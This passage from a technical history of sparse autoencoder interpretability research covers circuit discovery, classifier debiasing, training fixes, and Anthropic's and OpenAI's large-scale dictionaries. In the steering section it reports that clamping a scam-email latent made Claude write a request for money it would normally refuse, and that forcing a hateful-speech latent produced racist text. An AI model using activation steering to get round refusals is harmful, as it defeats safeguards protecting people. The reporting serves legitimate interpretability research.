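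Other researchers also used the code. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks mentions running its evaluation script on SAEs that people sent him. In *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, Karvonen later counted eight tested designs in the repository. He put the cost of training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on a 2-billion-parameter model at about $1.20 in total.

### From latents to a circuit

To find a circuit, the researchers first need a number that measures the behaviour. One of their examples is subject–verb agreement. They take pairs of inputs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and compute

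m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The value should be low for the singular and high for the plural, and the task is to find the latents responsible for the difference.

They rewrite every activation vector as

x = b + f₁v₁ + … + fₙvₙ + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of a latent, vᵢ is its decoder direction and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Including the error term ε makes the equation exact, so substituting the right-hand side for x leaves the model's output unchanged. Each latent is then a node in the model's computation, and so is each error vector.

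A node's importance is the change in m when the researchers run the model on "The teacher" but give that node the value it has on "The teachers". Cunningham's group had measured effects by removing latents one at a time. With 19 SAEs of 32,768 latents, that would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from a gradient:

effect of a ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a on "The teachers" − a on "The teacher")

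Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. Nanda had described the technique, attribution patching, in 2022.

To see how the effect divides among the nodes, suppose x has two dimensions and the gradient of m with respect to x is (1, 0.5).

- A latent for plural nouns has direction (0.6, 0.8) and rises from 0 to 3. Its slope is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so its effect is 3.
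- A latent for "the" has activation 2 on both inputs, so its effect is 0.
- The error vector changes by (0.2, 0.2), so its effect is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The total, 3.3, equals the result of applying the same formula to the whole change in x. If the threshold for keeping a node is 0.1, the plural latent and the error stay in the circuit, and the latent for "the" is removed.

The gradient is measured at a single point, so an estimate based on it can be wrong. If m were ReLU(a − 1) and a rose from 0 to 3, the true effect would be 2, but the estimate would be zero because the slope at 0 is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. In this example, seven of the ten slopes are 1, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. On real data, the single-point estimate was usually accurate but was too low in the first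 MLP layer and the early residual stream. Averaging largely corrected this.

The researchers estimate the effect of links between nodes in a similar way. If an upstream latent rises by 3, each unit of that rise adds 0.5 to a downstream latent, and each unit added to the downstream latent adds 2 to m, then the link's effect is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. For links from one layer's residual stream to the next, they subtract the part of the effect that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, to avoid counting it twice. They average the effects over many examples and discard every node and link whose average falls below a threshold.

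Code that reproduces the method has to treat ε as a constant when computing the latents' gradients. Because ε is computed as x minus the reconstruction, it would otherwise cancel the effect of any change in a latent, and every latent's gradient would be zero.

### Circuits of latents against circuits of neurons

To test a circuit, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

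faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" here means that every node has its average value. On agreement tasks in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the conference version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. In the opposite test, removing a few nodes from Pythia-70M destroyed its performance on the task, while it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same.

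Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the counts unfairly favor the latents, because each error node is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as a single node. They also report results without the error nodes. Leaving out the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but leaving out those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits therefore depend partly on information that the SAEs did not capture.

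The paper also uses "neuron" in an unusual way, to mean any single coordinate of the vectors it studies. These include the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status. The hidden units inside an MLP layer might have been a stronger baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since argued that neurons can give sparse circuits too.

People rated the latents as easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 32.6 for random neurons, 52.8 for random latents, and 62.3 for latents from the circuit for agreement across a relative clause. The raters were not a typical group of people, since they came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety.

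That circuit handles sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has". The researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the clause begins and ends. The attention layers carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where other latents favour the matching verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its latents. But the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

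The group also ran the method without choosing the behaviours in advance. They used a clustering technique from Michaud's earlier work to sort passages by the model's internal state, and a program then built a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. In one cluster, the model predicts the next number in a list, and the circuit combines general latents for counting upwards with narrow ones for repeated patterns. The researchers say that evaluating these circuits is an open problem.

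### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

The paper's most practical experiment asks whether someone can use latents to correct a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The data are short professional biographies. In the training set every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender alone. The usual remedies need some extra examples, such as male nurses, in which the two cues come apart. Marks and colleagues did without them and used a procedure they call SHIFT:

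1. Train a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations and find the circuit behind its answers. This one had 67 latents.
2. Read the text on which each latent activates and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to a person's profession. The researchers rejected 55, including one that promotes "husband" and "née" in biographies of women. They kept one for words related to nursing.
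3. Set the rejected latents to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data, with those latents still switched off.

They then tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the gender column below, 50% is ideal because it means the classifier's answers reveal nothing about gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

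| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier built on 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 latents, chosen with the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
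| Classifier trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers could not apply SHIFT to neurons because they could not tell what the neurons meant. They instead used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, but still got a much worse result.

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, gives a much simpler explanation for most of the gain. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to the SAE on the embeddings. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, about nine tenths of the full improvement. Because the embeddings come before any layer has run, these latents can respond only to the token itself, such as "she" or a woman's name. Deleting gendered words from the biographies might therefore have worked nearly as well without an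 SAE. The post argues that the dataset is too simple to show whether SHIFT can remove a subtler cue, not that SHIFT is a bad method, and points to later tests on harder problems.

### Fudan's Othello circuits

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai published its own method for connecting latents a month before the Northeastern paper. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by surrounding them in a line. Researchers could already read the state of the board from such a model by training classifiers on its activations, so the group could check the latents against those results.

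All six authors worked at Fudan. They used a standard recipe, with separate encoder and decoder weights and an L1 penalty, and thanked both Cunningham's group and Anthropic for publishing their procedures. Their analysis code used TransformerLens. Like Marks and Mueller, they trained on layer outputs, and cited Nanda's argument for using MLP outputs. They noted that the MATS group working on attention SAEs had reached the same view about attention outputs at about the same time.

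Their method never replaces one activation with another. The Fudan group wanted to avoid this because it can put the model into an internal state that no real input would produce. Instead they use the fact that the residual stream is a sum. An attention layer reads that sum at earlier tokens, multiplies it by fixed matrices and weights the results. If the weights count as constants, each earlier latent makes a separate contribution to each later one:

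contribution = (attention weight) × (activation of the earlier latent) × (e · W_O W_V d)

where d is the earlier latent's decoder direction, W_V and W_O are the attention head's matrices, and e is the later latent's encoder row.

MLP layers are not linear, so the group approximates each latent's contribution. It records how far each neuron is switched on for the actual input, keeps that fixed, and divides the neuron's output among the latents that feed it. Suppose two latents add 3 and −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The neuron is on, and they receive credit for 3 and −1. If they add −3 and 1, the neuron is off and both receive zero, although the first latent is the reason it is off. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In a check on 180 latents, the method and direct removal of latents agreed, on average, on about four of the five most important causes.

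The SAEs learned every type of feature that researchers had previously found with classifiers: the current move, the contents of each square, empty squares and legal moves. In one circuit, one attention head copied information from the player's own earlier moves and another copied it from the opponent's. In a second circuit, an MLP layer combined three latents for three consecutive squares to detect that the middle piece had changed colour.

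These are selected examples from particular games, and He and colleagues do not claim to explain the model in general. Their SAEs were also poor, with about 75% of the latents dead. In the late MLP layers, L0 was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the vectors, so the decomposition was barely sparse. The group suspected that it had set the sparsity penalty too low, but also thought that Othello positions have denser features than language. It later trained SAEs on Llama models.

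### Features with more than one dimension

Every SAE described so far gives each latent one direction and one strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), from MIT in May, argues that some features need more. The days of the week are the main example. If a model places them at equal intervals around a circle, the position of day k is

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and moving forward three days means turning by three sevenths of a circle. Starting from Friday, the same turn arrives at Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week. The feature needs both coordinates, since the first alone has the same value for day 1 and day 6.

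An SAE can still represent such a circle, for instance with one latent for each day, but someone who reads the latents one at a time sees seven separate detectors and misses their order. The MIT group therefore used SAEs to search for groups of latents that together form a feature with several dimensions, and designed a test for whether such a feature can be split into simpler ones. The group found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months, and that positions on the circle between two days correspond to times between those days.

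This last claim is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether activations that seem to lie between two days reflect movement around the circle. It takes tens of thousands of passages that end in a weekday, replaces the final word with each of the seven days, and compares the results. If the preceding text pushes all seven points in the same direction, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday carries little information about time. But even on that view, the seven days share a structure that a list of separate latents would not show.

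### A test against known variables

Conjecture could compare its SAEs with the right answer only on toy data. In May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a way to do something similar in a real model, which they described in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They list no university and credit MATS, but they raise the same question as the university groups, whether latents are useful for anything.

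They used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where a 2023 study had already worked out which attention heads do what. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the circuit needs three variables: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and which of them came first. Knowing these, the researchers could build a dictionary by simple averaging. The direction for a value is

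u = (average activation on prompts with that value) − (average activation on all prompts)

Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), prompts whose answer is Mary average (3, 1), and prompts whose answer is Anna average (1, 4). The directions are (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 3) for Anna. Subtracting the Mary direction from an activation of (3.2, 1.1) and adding the Anna direction changes Mary to Anna and gives (1.2, 4.1).

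Three such directions per activation were enough to approximate the circuit's activations well. Swapping one direction for another changed the model's answer as intended at least 80% of the time. The benchmark for the intended change was replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the new value.

The researchers then trained SAEs with Anthropic's architecture and let a search algorithm choose which latents to remove and add for each prompt, whether or not anyone could interpret them. SAEs trained only on prompts of this kind could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, using up to six latents. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more, and sometimes the edit replaced nearly the whole activation. These SAEs did no better than a deliberately weakened SAE that was trained on the task with its decoder directions fixed at random.

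Both kinds of SAE contained many interpretable latents that matched the known variables, including particular names in particular positions, though these latents gave poor control over the model. They also agreed with the 2023 study's account of each attention head. For the SAEs trained on the task, keeping only the latents that matched well often preserved most of the model's performance.

Makelov and colleagues traced some of the weakness to two tendencies of SAEs, both of which also appeared in toy models. First, SAEs tend to learn a strong variable and miss a slightly weaker one, even when both matter equally to the output. In one attention head, the SAEs found latents for many of the answer names but few for the repeated names, across a wide range of settings. When the researchers weakened the answer names in the activations, latents for the repeated names began to appear. Second, SAEs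 tend to split a variable with only two values, such as which name came first, into many latents with no clear meaning.

Makelov and colleagues cautioned that they had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively and that better training might improve the scores considerably. The averaged dictionary also had an advantage no SAE has, because the researchers chose its variables in advance. Marks and colleagues defend SAEs in general on the ground that methods that start from labels cannot find a mechanism nobody has thought of. But where the variable is already known, as it often is in practice, simple averaging took less compute and worked better. By June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were citing the Northeastern code, the circuits paper and Makelov's tests. Google DeepMind reported negative results of its own in 2025.

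## Repairs to the training method, January to May 2024

Sparse autoencoders trained with Anthropic's October 2023 method had two faults. The L1 penalty made the activations of latents too small, and many latents died, especially in large dictionaries. Between January and May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, at Google DeepMind and on public forums published repairs for both. Anthropic described its repairs in monthly updates, which it asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The updates contained formulas and settings but no code.

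### Why an L1 penalty shrinks latents

Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and an input that contains its feature at strength x. If the latent's activation a could take any value, training would minimise

(x − a)² + λa

The slope with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = x − λ/2

With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 0.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, lower than the 0.40 at the correct activation of 1. A feature of strength 3 also shrinks by 0.2, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. If x is below 0.2, any activation above zero increases the loss, so the best activation is zero.

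The same subtraction therefore shrinks strong activations and removes weak ones. Sparsity depends on removing the weak ones, so a good repair has to keep the threshold and add 0.2 back to the strong activations.

### Gentler penalties

The obvious remedy is a penalty that stops growing once a latent is clearly active. In February 2024 Anthropic reported on the penalty (A/B)·tanh(Ba). Near zero its slope is A, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient A, but for large activations the slope is almost zero. With A = 0.4 and B = 2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of about 0.985, compared with 0.8 under the L1 penalty.

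This worked very well by the usual measures, with the SAEs recovering more of the model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, because many of them activated far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The team varied both parameters and the architecture, couldn't fix the problem, and set the idea aside. Any other repair could also improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction while making the latents worse.

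A forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tried a milder change on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. It replaced each activation in the penalty with its square root, which rises more slowly as the activation grows, so strong features shrink less than weak ones. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 shrinks by about 0.11 and one of strength 3 by about 0.06. The post also removed the latents with the lowest activations, which were mostly uninterpretable, and reported lower reconstruction error with fewer active latents.

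### Rescaling after training

Another option is to keep the penalty during training and repair the damage afterwards, as Wright and Sharkey (2024) did in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. Their forum post came out of MATS, where Sharkey was now a mentor. It started from the damage that Cunningham's group had measured when they replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with a reconstruction.

One repair starts from a trained SAE and keeps its encoder fixed, so the same latents activate on the same inputs and the SAE stays as sparse as it was. It then gives each latent a learned multiplier and trains the SAE again without the sparsity penalty, so training no longer favors small activations.

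A multiplier cannot exactly undo a subtraction, though. If a latent gives 0.8 for a feature of strength 1 and 2.8 for one of strength 3, multiplying by 1.25 corrects the first but turns the second into 3.5. If both strengths are equally common, the best compromise is about 1.08, which gives 0.87 and 3.04 and leaves most of the error on the weaker activation. Anthropic called the approach promising in its February update and hoped to see more work on it.

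### ProLU and gated autoencoders

In April two groups published encoders that separate the threshold from the activation. Taggart's *ProLU* (2024), a forum post of 23 April with an implementation in PyTorch, replaces the ReLU with a function of two inputs:

ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here b is the latent's encoder bias, and m is the dot product of the encoder row with the difference between the input and the output bias. In an ordinary SAE, b sets the threshold and is also added to every output above it. With b = −0.2, a ReLU turns m values of 0.1, 1 and 2 into 0, 0.8 and 1.8. ProLU turns them into 0, 1 and 2, so doubling an m value above the threshold doubles the output.

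Training b is difficult because a small change in b moves the threshold but almost never changes the output for a particular input, so the gradient with respect to b is zero. Taggart therefore tested two artificial gradients as substitutes. *ProLU* acknowledges a very similar activation function, TRec, from a paper on autoencoders published a decade earlier.

Taggart reported that SAEs with ProLU had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than SAEs with either the L1 or the square-root penalty. But ProLU alone does not remove all shrinkage. If there is still an L1 penalty on the latents, training can lower the penalty by shortening the encoder rows. For a feature that always has strength 1, an encoder weight of w gives a loss of (1 − w)² + 0.4w, which is again lowest at w = 0.8.

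Google DeepMind's gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues released as a preprint the same month, applies the penalty somewhere else. One part of the encoder decides which latents are active, and another decides how strongly:

gate = W_gate(x − b) + b_gate

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + b_mag)

z = magnitude where gate > 0, and 0 elsewhere

Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, so the new design needs only two extra numbers per latent. The loss has three terms:

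loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of ReLU(gate)) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term of the loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises the gate values but not the magnitudes. The third is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses the positive gate values in place of the latents. Without this third term, the penalty could push the gates shut, because the gate's on–off decision passes back no gradient from the first term. The third term treats the decoder as fixed, so the shrunken gate values do not distort the dictionary.

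In the one-dimensional example, let the gate be x − 0.2 and the magnitude be x. For x = 1, the gate is 0.8, so it is open and the latent's activation is 1. The three loss terms are 0, 0.32 and 0.04. The gate's value has shrunk as an ordinary latent's would, but the final reconstruction does not use that value.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For a similar quality of reconstruction, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones. They also removed shrinkage over the usual range of settings, and their latents were about as interpretable. The interpretability result matters most because Anthropic's tanh penalty had improved the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity but made the latents less interpretable. Nanda and Conmy, Bloom's mentors at MATS, co-wrote the paper with six others. A conference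 version appeared at NeurIPS later that year, and OpenAI included both ProLU and gated SAEs in its own comparison.

Reconstructions had problems besides shrinkage. In its April update, Anthropic described a test by Gurnee, an outside researcher, on GPT-2 small. Replacing an activation vector with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions significantly more than adding a random error of the same size. This held even after Gurnee allowed for the difference in length between the original vector and its reconstruction. So the errors were systematic in ways that making the latents larger would not correct.

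### Ghost gradients

Resampling revived dead latents only at a few fixed points in training. In January 2024 Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a remedy that works at every step. Anthropic called it ghost grads:

1. Run the SAE as usual, and compute the residual (the input minus its reconstruction) and the squared error.
2. Run it again using only latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential in place of the ReLU.
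3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and the scaled output.
5. Rescale that error to the same size as the ordinary squared error, and add it to the loss.

Training treats the scale factors in steps 3 and 5 as constants. The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a latent with a very negative input receives a gradient.

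Suppose the residual is (2, 0), and a dead latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and an input of −1. The exponential gives 0.37, for an output of (0.22, 0.29). Step 3 scales this output to half the length of the residual, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The squared error is then 1.4² + 0.8² = 2.6, and increasing the latent's activation would reduce it. The gradient therefore raises the latent's input towards the point where it would activate normally. It also turns the latent's direction towards (1, 0), the direction of the residual, which is the part of the input that the live latents have missed.

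In Anthropic's tests, few or no latents stayed dead, and the SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could be dead even with resampling.

The evidence for ghost gradients weakened within weeks. In February Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so ghost gradients applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had also helped substantially only on one-layer models and made little difference on larger ones. An outside replication found that they did worse than resampling. By Anthropic's March update, other changes and bug fixes had made them unnecessary. By then, Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, which were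 trained with ghost gradients, had been public for about a month. OpenAI later used a related auxiliary loss.

The February update also explained why latents that almost never activate share an encoder direction, as Nanda had found. Some MLP neurons are only weakly active on any text. Anthropic's SAE subtracts a learned bias before encoding, so each of these neurons gives the encoder nearly the same non-zero number every time. If that number is −0.3, a weight of 1 on the neuron lowers the latent's input by 0.3 on every token, as a more negative bias would. The gradients that push a useless latent to activate less therefore build up its weights on the same few neurons and shrink the rest. This may also be why Nanda's rare latents lacked the large negative biases he expected. The team concluded that the penalty was killing latents before they had learned to represent anything useful.

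### The April recipe

In April Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a new training method with fewer special procedures. They thought the most important change was to the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the decoder column for latent i, and its length can now change. The old penalty worked only with columns of length 1. Under the new one, a latent of 0.4 with a column of length 2 incurs the same penalty as a latent of 0.8 with a column of length 1. Training therefore no longer requires the rescaling, or the gradient adjustment, that Nanda had got partly wrong. After training, the team rescales the columns to length 1, which leaves the reconstructions unchanged and makes the latents easier to compare.

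Several other changes affect how latents start out:

- λ begins at zero and rises to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to find a direction before the penalty reaches full strength.
- Each encoder row starts as a copy of its decoder column, so a latent responds from the beginning to the direction it writes.
- Both biases start at zero, and the SAE no longer subtracts the output bias from its input. The geometric median, which Bloom had only recently adopted, was gone.
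- A single constant rescales the data so that vectors with n entries have an average length of √n. The same λ, by default 5, then has roughly the same meaning for any subject model.

Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so the team used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. It could now train SAEs with several million latents without trouble, whereas the October recipe often gave large SAEs many dead or nearly identical latents. It had not tested each change separately. These are its results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, with L0 first and then the share of loss recovered:

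| Activations | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100; 98.3% | 39; 96.4% | 20; 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264; 96.8% | 70; 92.9% | 26; 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82; 95.7% | 33; 90.4% | 9; 83.9% |

The recipe did little about shrinkage. The team listed this among the things still to improve and suggested Wright and Sharkey's extra training as a possible addition. L0 was also an unstable measure. Training for twice as long with half as many latents could lower it by 30% while changing the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%.

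### Predicting how large a dictionary to train

The same update has a note by Jack Lindsey and others on scaling laws, formulas that predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. For a fixed input size, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The same amount of compute can therefore train many latents for a few steps or fewer latents for more steps. Lindsey's team varied both numbers for SAEs trained on a four-layer transformer and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute.

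Anthropic then repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split between latents and training steps at each compute budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster.

The formulas let the team choose settings for an expensive run without trying many of them at full size, but they predict only the training loss. The note says that a lower loss does not always mean more useful latents, and that at large enough scales the two could stop being related.

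### Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May, applied the April recipe to a commercial model. Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, and the team studied the residual stream halfway through it. Hoagy Cunningham, of the independent group, and Callum McDougall, who had reproduced Anthropic's latent browser, were among the people who wrote the paper. The team trained SAEs of three sizes:

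| Latents | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The April recipe had almost eliminated dead latents in smaller tests, but it did not do so at this scale. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones. Each SAE used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

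#### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAEs were trained only on text, but this latent also activated on pictures of the bridge. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

A latent for errors in code was more abstract. It responded to division by zero and to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, including one that adds only by calling another function.

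For four latents with simple meanings, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they were studying, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages per latent fitted their interpretation, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest activations all fitted well, and weaker ones less so. An outside post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that names taken from the strongest examples give a false sense of security, because most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton's team thought very weak activations mattered little, and had found that setting them to zero made latents more specific without adding much error. ProLU and gated SAEs learn a threshold during training, below which activations are set to zero.

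The team also compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. The latents weren't copies of neurons. For 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

#### Steering the model

To test whether latents affect behaviour, the researchers held one at a chosen value while Claude wrote its answer. They usually set it to several times the highest activation they had observed:

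- With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at 10 times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.
- With the code-error latent at 3 times its maximum, it invented an error message for correct code. At −5 times, it ignored a real error and gave the output that working code would have produced.
- With the addition latent at 5 times its maximum, it said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3, and explained that the function adds.
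- With a latent for scam emails at 10 times its maximum, it wrote a request for money that it would normally refuse to write.

In each case the researchers had interpreted the latent from text that activated it, so its effect on the output was a separate test of that interpretation. But they forced the latents to values far outside the range the model produces by itself. The demonstrations therefore show what a latent can do when forced, and are much weaker evidence of its part in ordinary answers. Templeton and colleagues similarly note that although forcing on a latent for hateful speech produced racist text, this does not mean that Claude would write such text in normal use.

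In an experiment closer to normal conditions, the team gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed each active latent in turn. The latents with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which a person might also think of in working out the answer. These were not the most active latents. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, so a list of the most active ones would have left it out. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no informative steps at this layer.

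Templeton and colleagues also tried an alternative that needs less computation, which is to subtract the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another. With only a handful of examples, they could not interpret the resulting directions and mostly could not steer the model with them. Makelov and colleagues had got better results with averages, but they used many examples. Templeton and colleagues limited their claim to cases with few examples.

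#### How much the dictionaries missed

Claude could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or a little less than once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. A missing latent does not prove that the information is missing, because Claude might represent a rare concept through a combination of common ones, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

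The researchers found latents related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and flattery. They warned against reading much into this, since any model trained on a wide range of text will have been exposed to these ideas, and having a latent for lying doesn't mean that a model lies. They did not claim to have shown that any latent was useful for safety. They also still had no agreed way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, a problem Bricken and colleagues had reported in October.

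Because Sonnet is proprietary, the paper leaves out the model's size and the units on some plots. Readers could browse the latents online but could not run them on the model or repeat the steering experiments.

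## OpenAI's top-k autoencoders on GPT-4

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI published a large SAE. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens of text. Instead of using an L1 penalty, they allowed a fixed number of latents to be active on each token. Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end of training. The version published at ICLR in 2025 has the same main figures and scaling formula, but it omits one set of experiments and is more cautious about another.

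### When OpenAI began

OpenAI had been training SAEs for months by then. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* lists a set from OpenAI, trained on MLP activations and dated December 2023. The date could refer to training or release, so it is weak evidence by itself.

*Transformer Debugger* (2024), a forum post of 12 March by Dan Mossing, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI, announced a public tool for investigating why a small language model behaves as it does. A user might ask why the model predicts one token instead of another, or why an attention head attends to a particular word. The tool finds the neurons, attention heads and SAE latents that contribute most, shows automatically written explanations of them, and traces the connections between them. The user can also switch off a component and see what changes, all without writing code. OpenAI's demonstration videos used GPT-2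 small on indirect object identification, the task that Makelov and colleagues later used to test SAEs.

Five of the eleven contributors listed for *Transformer Debugger* are among the nine people who wrote the June paper. OpenAI had working SAEs by March 2024 at the latest, five months after Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, and may have had them only two months after that study.

Anthropic's October 2023 study may have prompted OpenAI to start this work, but the team already knew of the problem. Jeffrey Wu and Gabriel Goh had seen a draft of *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, and members of OpenAI's interpretability team had advised Cunningham's group in 2023.

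### Keeping the k largest latents

OpenAI's SAE has the same decoder as Anthropic's but a different encoder and a simpler loss:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest inputs to the latents and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and five latents receive inputs of 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.9, the result is 0, 2.1, 0, 1.2 and 0, as if the SAE had applied a threshold between 0.9 and 1.2. If the two largest inputs on the next token are 0.5 and 0.4, the SAE keeps those, so the threshold changes from token to token. An ordinary SAE has a fixed threshold for each latent.

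Top-k autoencoders don't need an L1 penalty because the activation rule already guarantees sparsity. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the L1 penalty meant that a feature of strength 2 had a lower loss when its latent was 1.8 than when it was 2. With top-k and k = 1, the three latents receive inputs of 2, −1 and −1. The SAE keeps the 2 and reconstructs the input exactly, and a smaller value would not lower the loss.

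Top-k does not help with the harder input from that example, where two features were present with strengths 2 and 1. With k = 2, the inputs to the latents are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The second feature's signal still cancels out, and the first latent is still too low. This error comes from overlapping directions and a one-step encoder, so removing the penalty does not fix it.

Top-k is also more practical because researchers can choose L0 in advance. With an L1 penalty, they have to train several SAEs with different values of λ to find one with the sparsity they want, and two SAEs rarely end up with exactly the same L0.

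To check that top-k SAEs had eliminated shrinkage, the team froze the decoder and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs, then searched for the activation values that gave the lowest error. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were higher on average than those the encoder had produced, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. Top-k SAEs showed no such bias. The corrected values improved both kinds of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them, so ReLU SAEs presumably also learned worse directions or chose the wrong latents.

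### Where top-k came from

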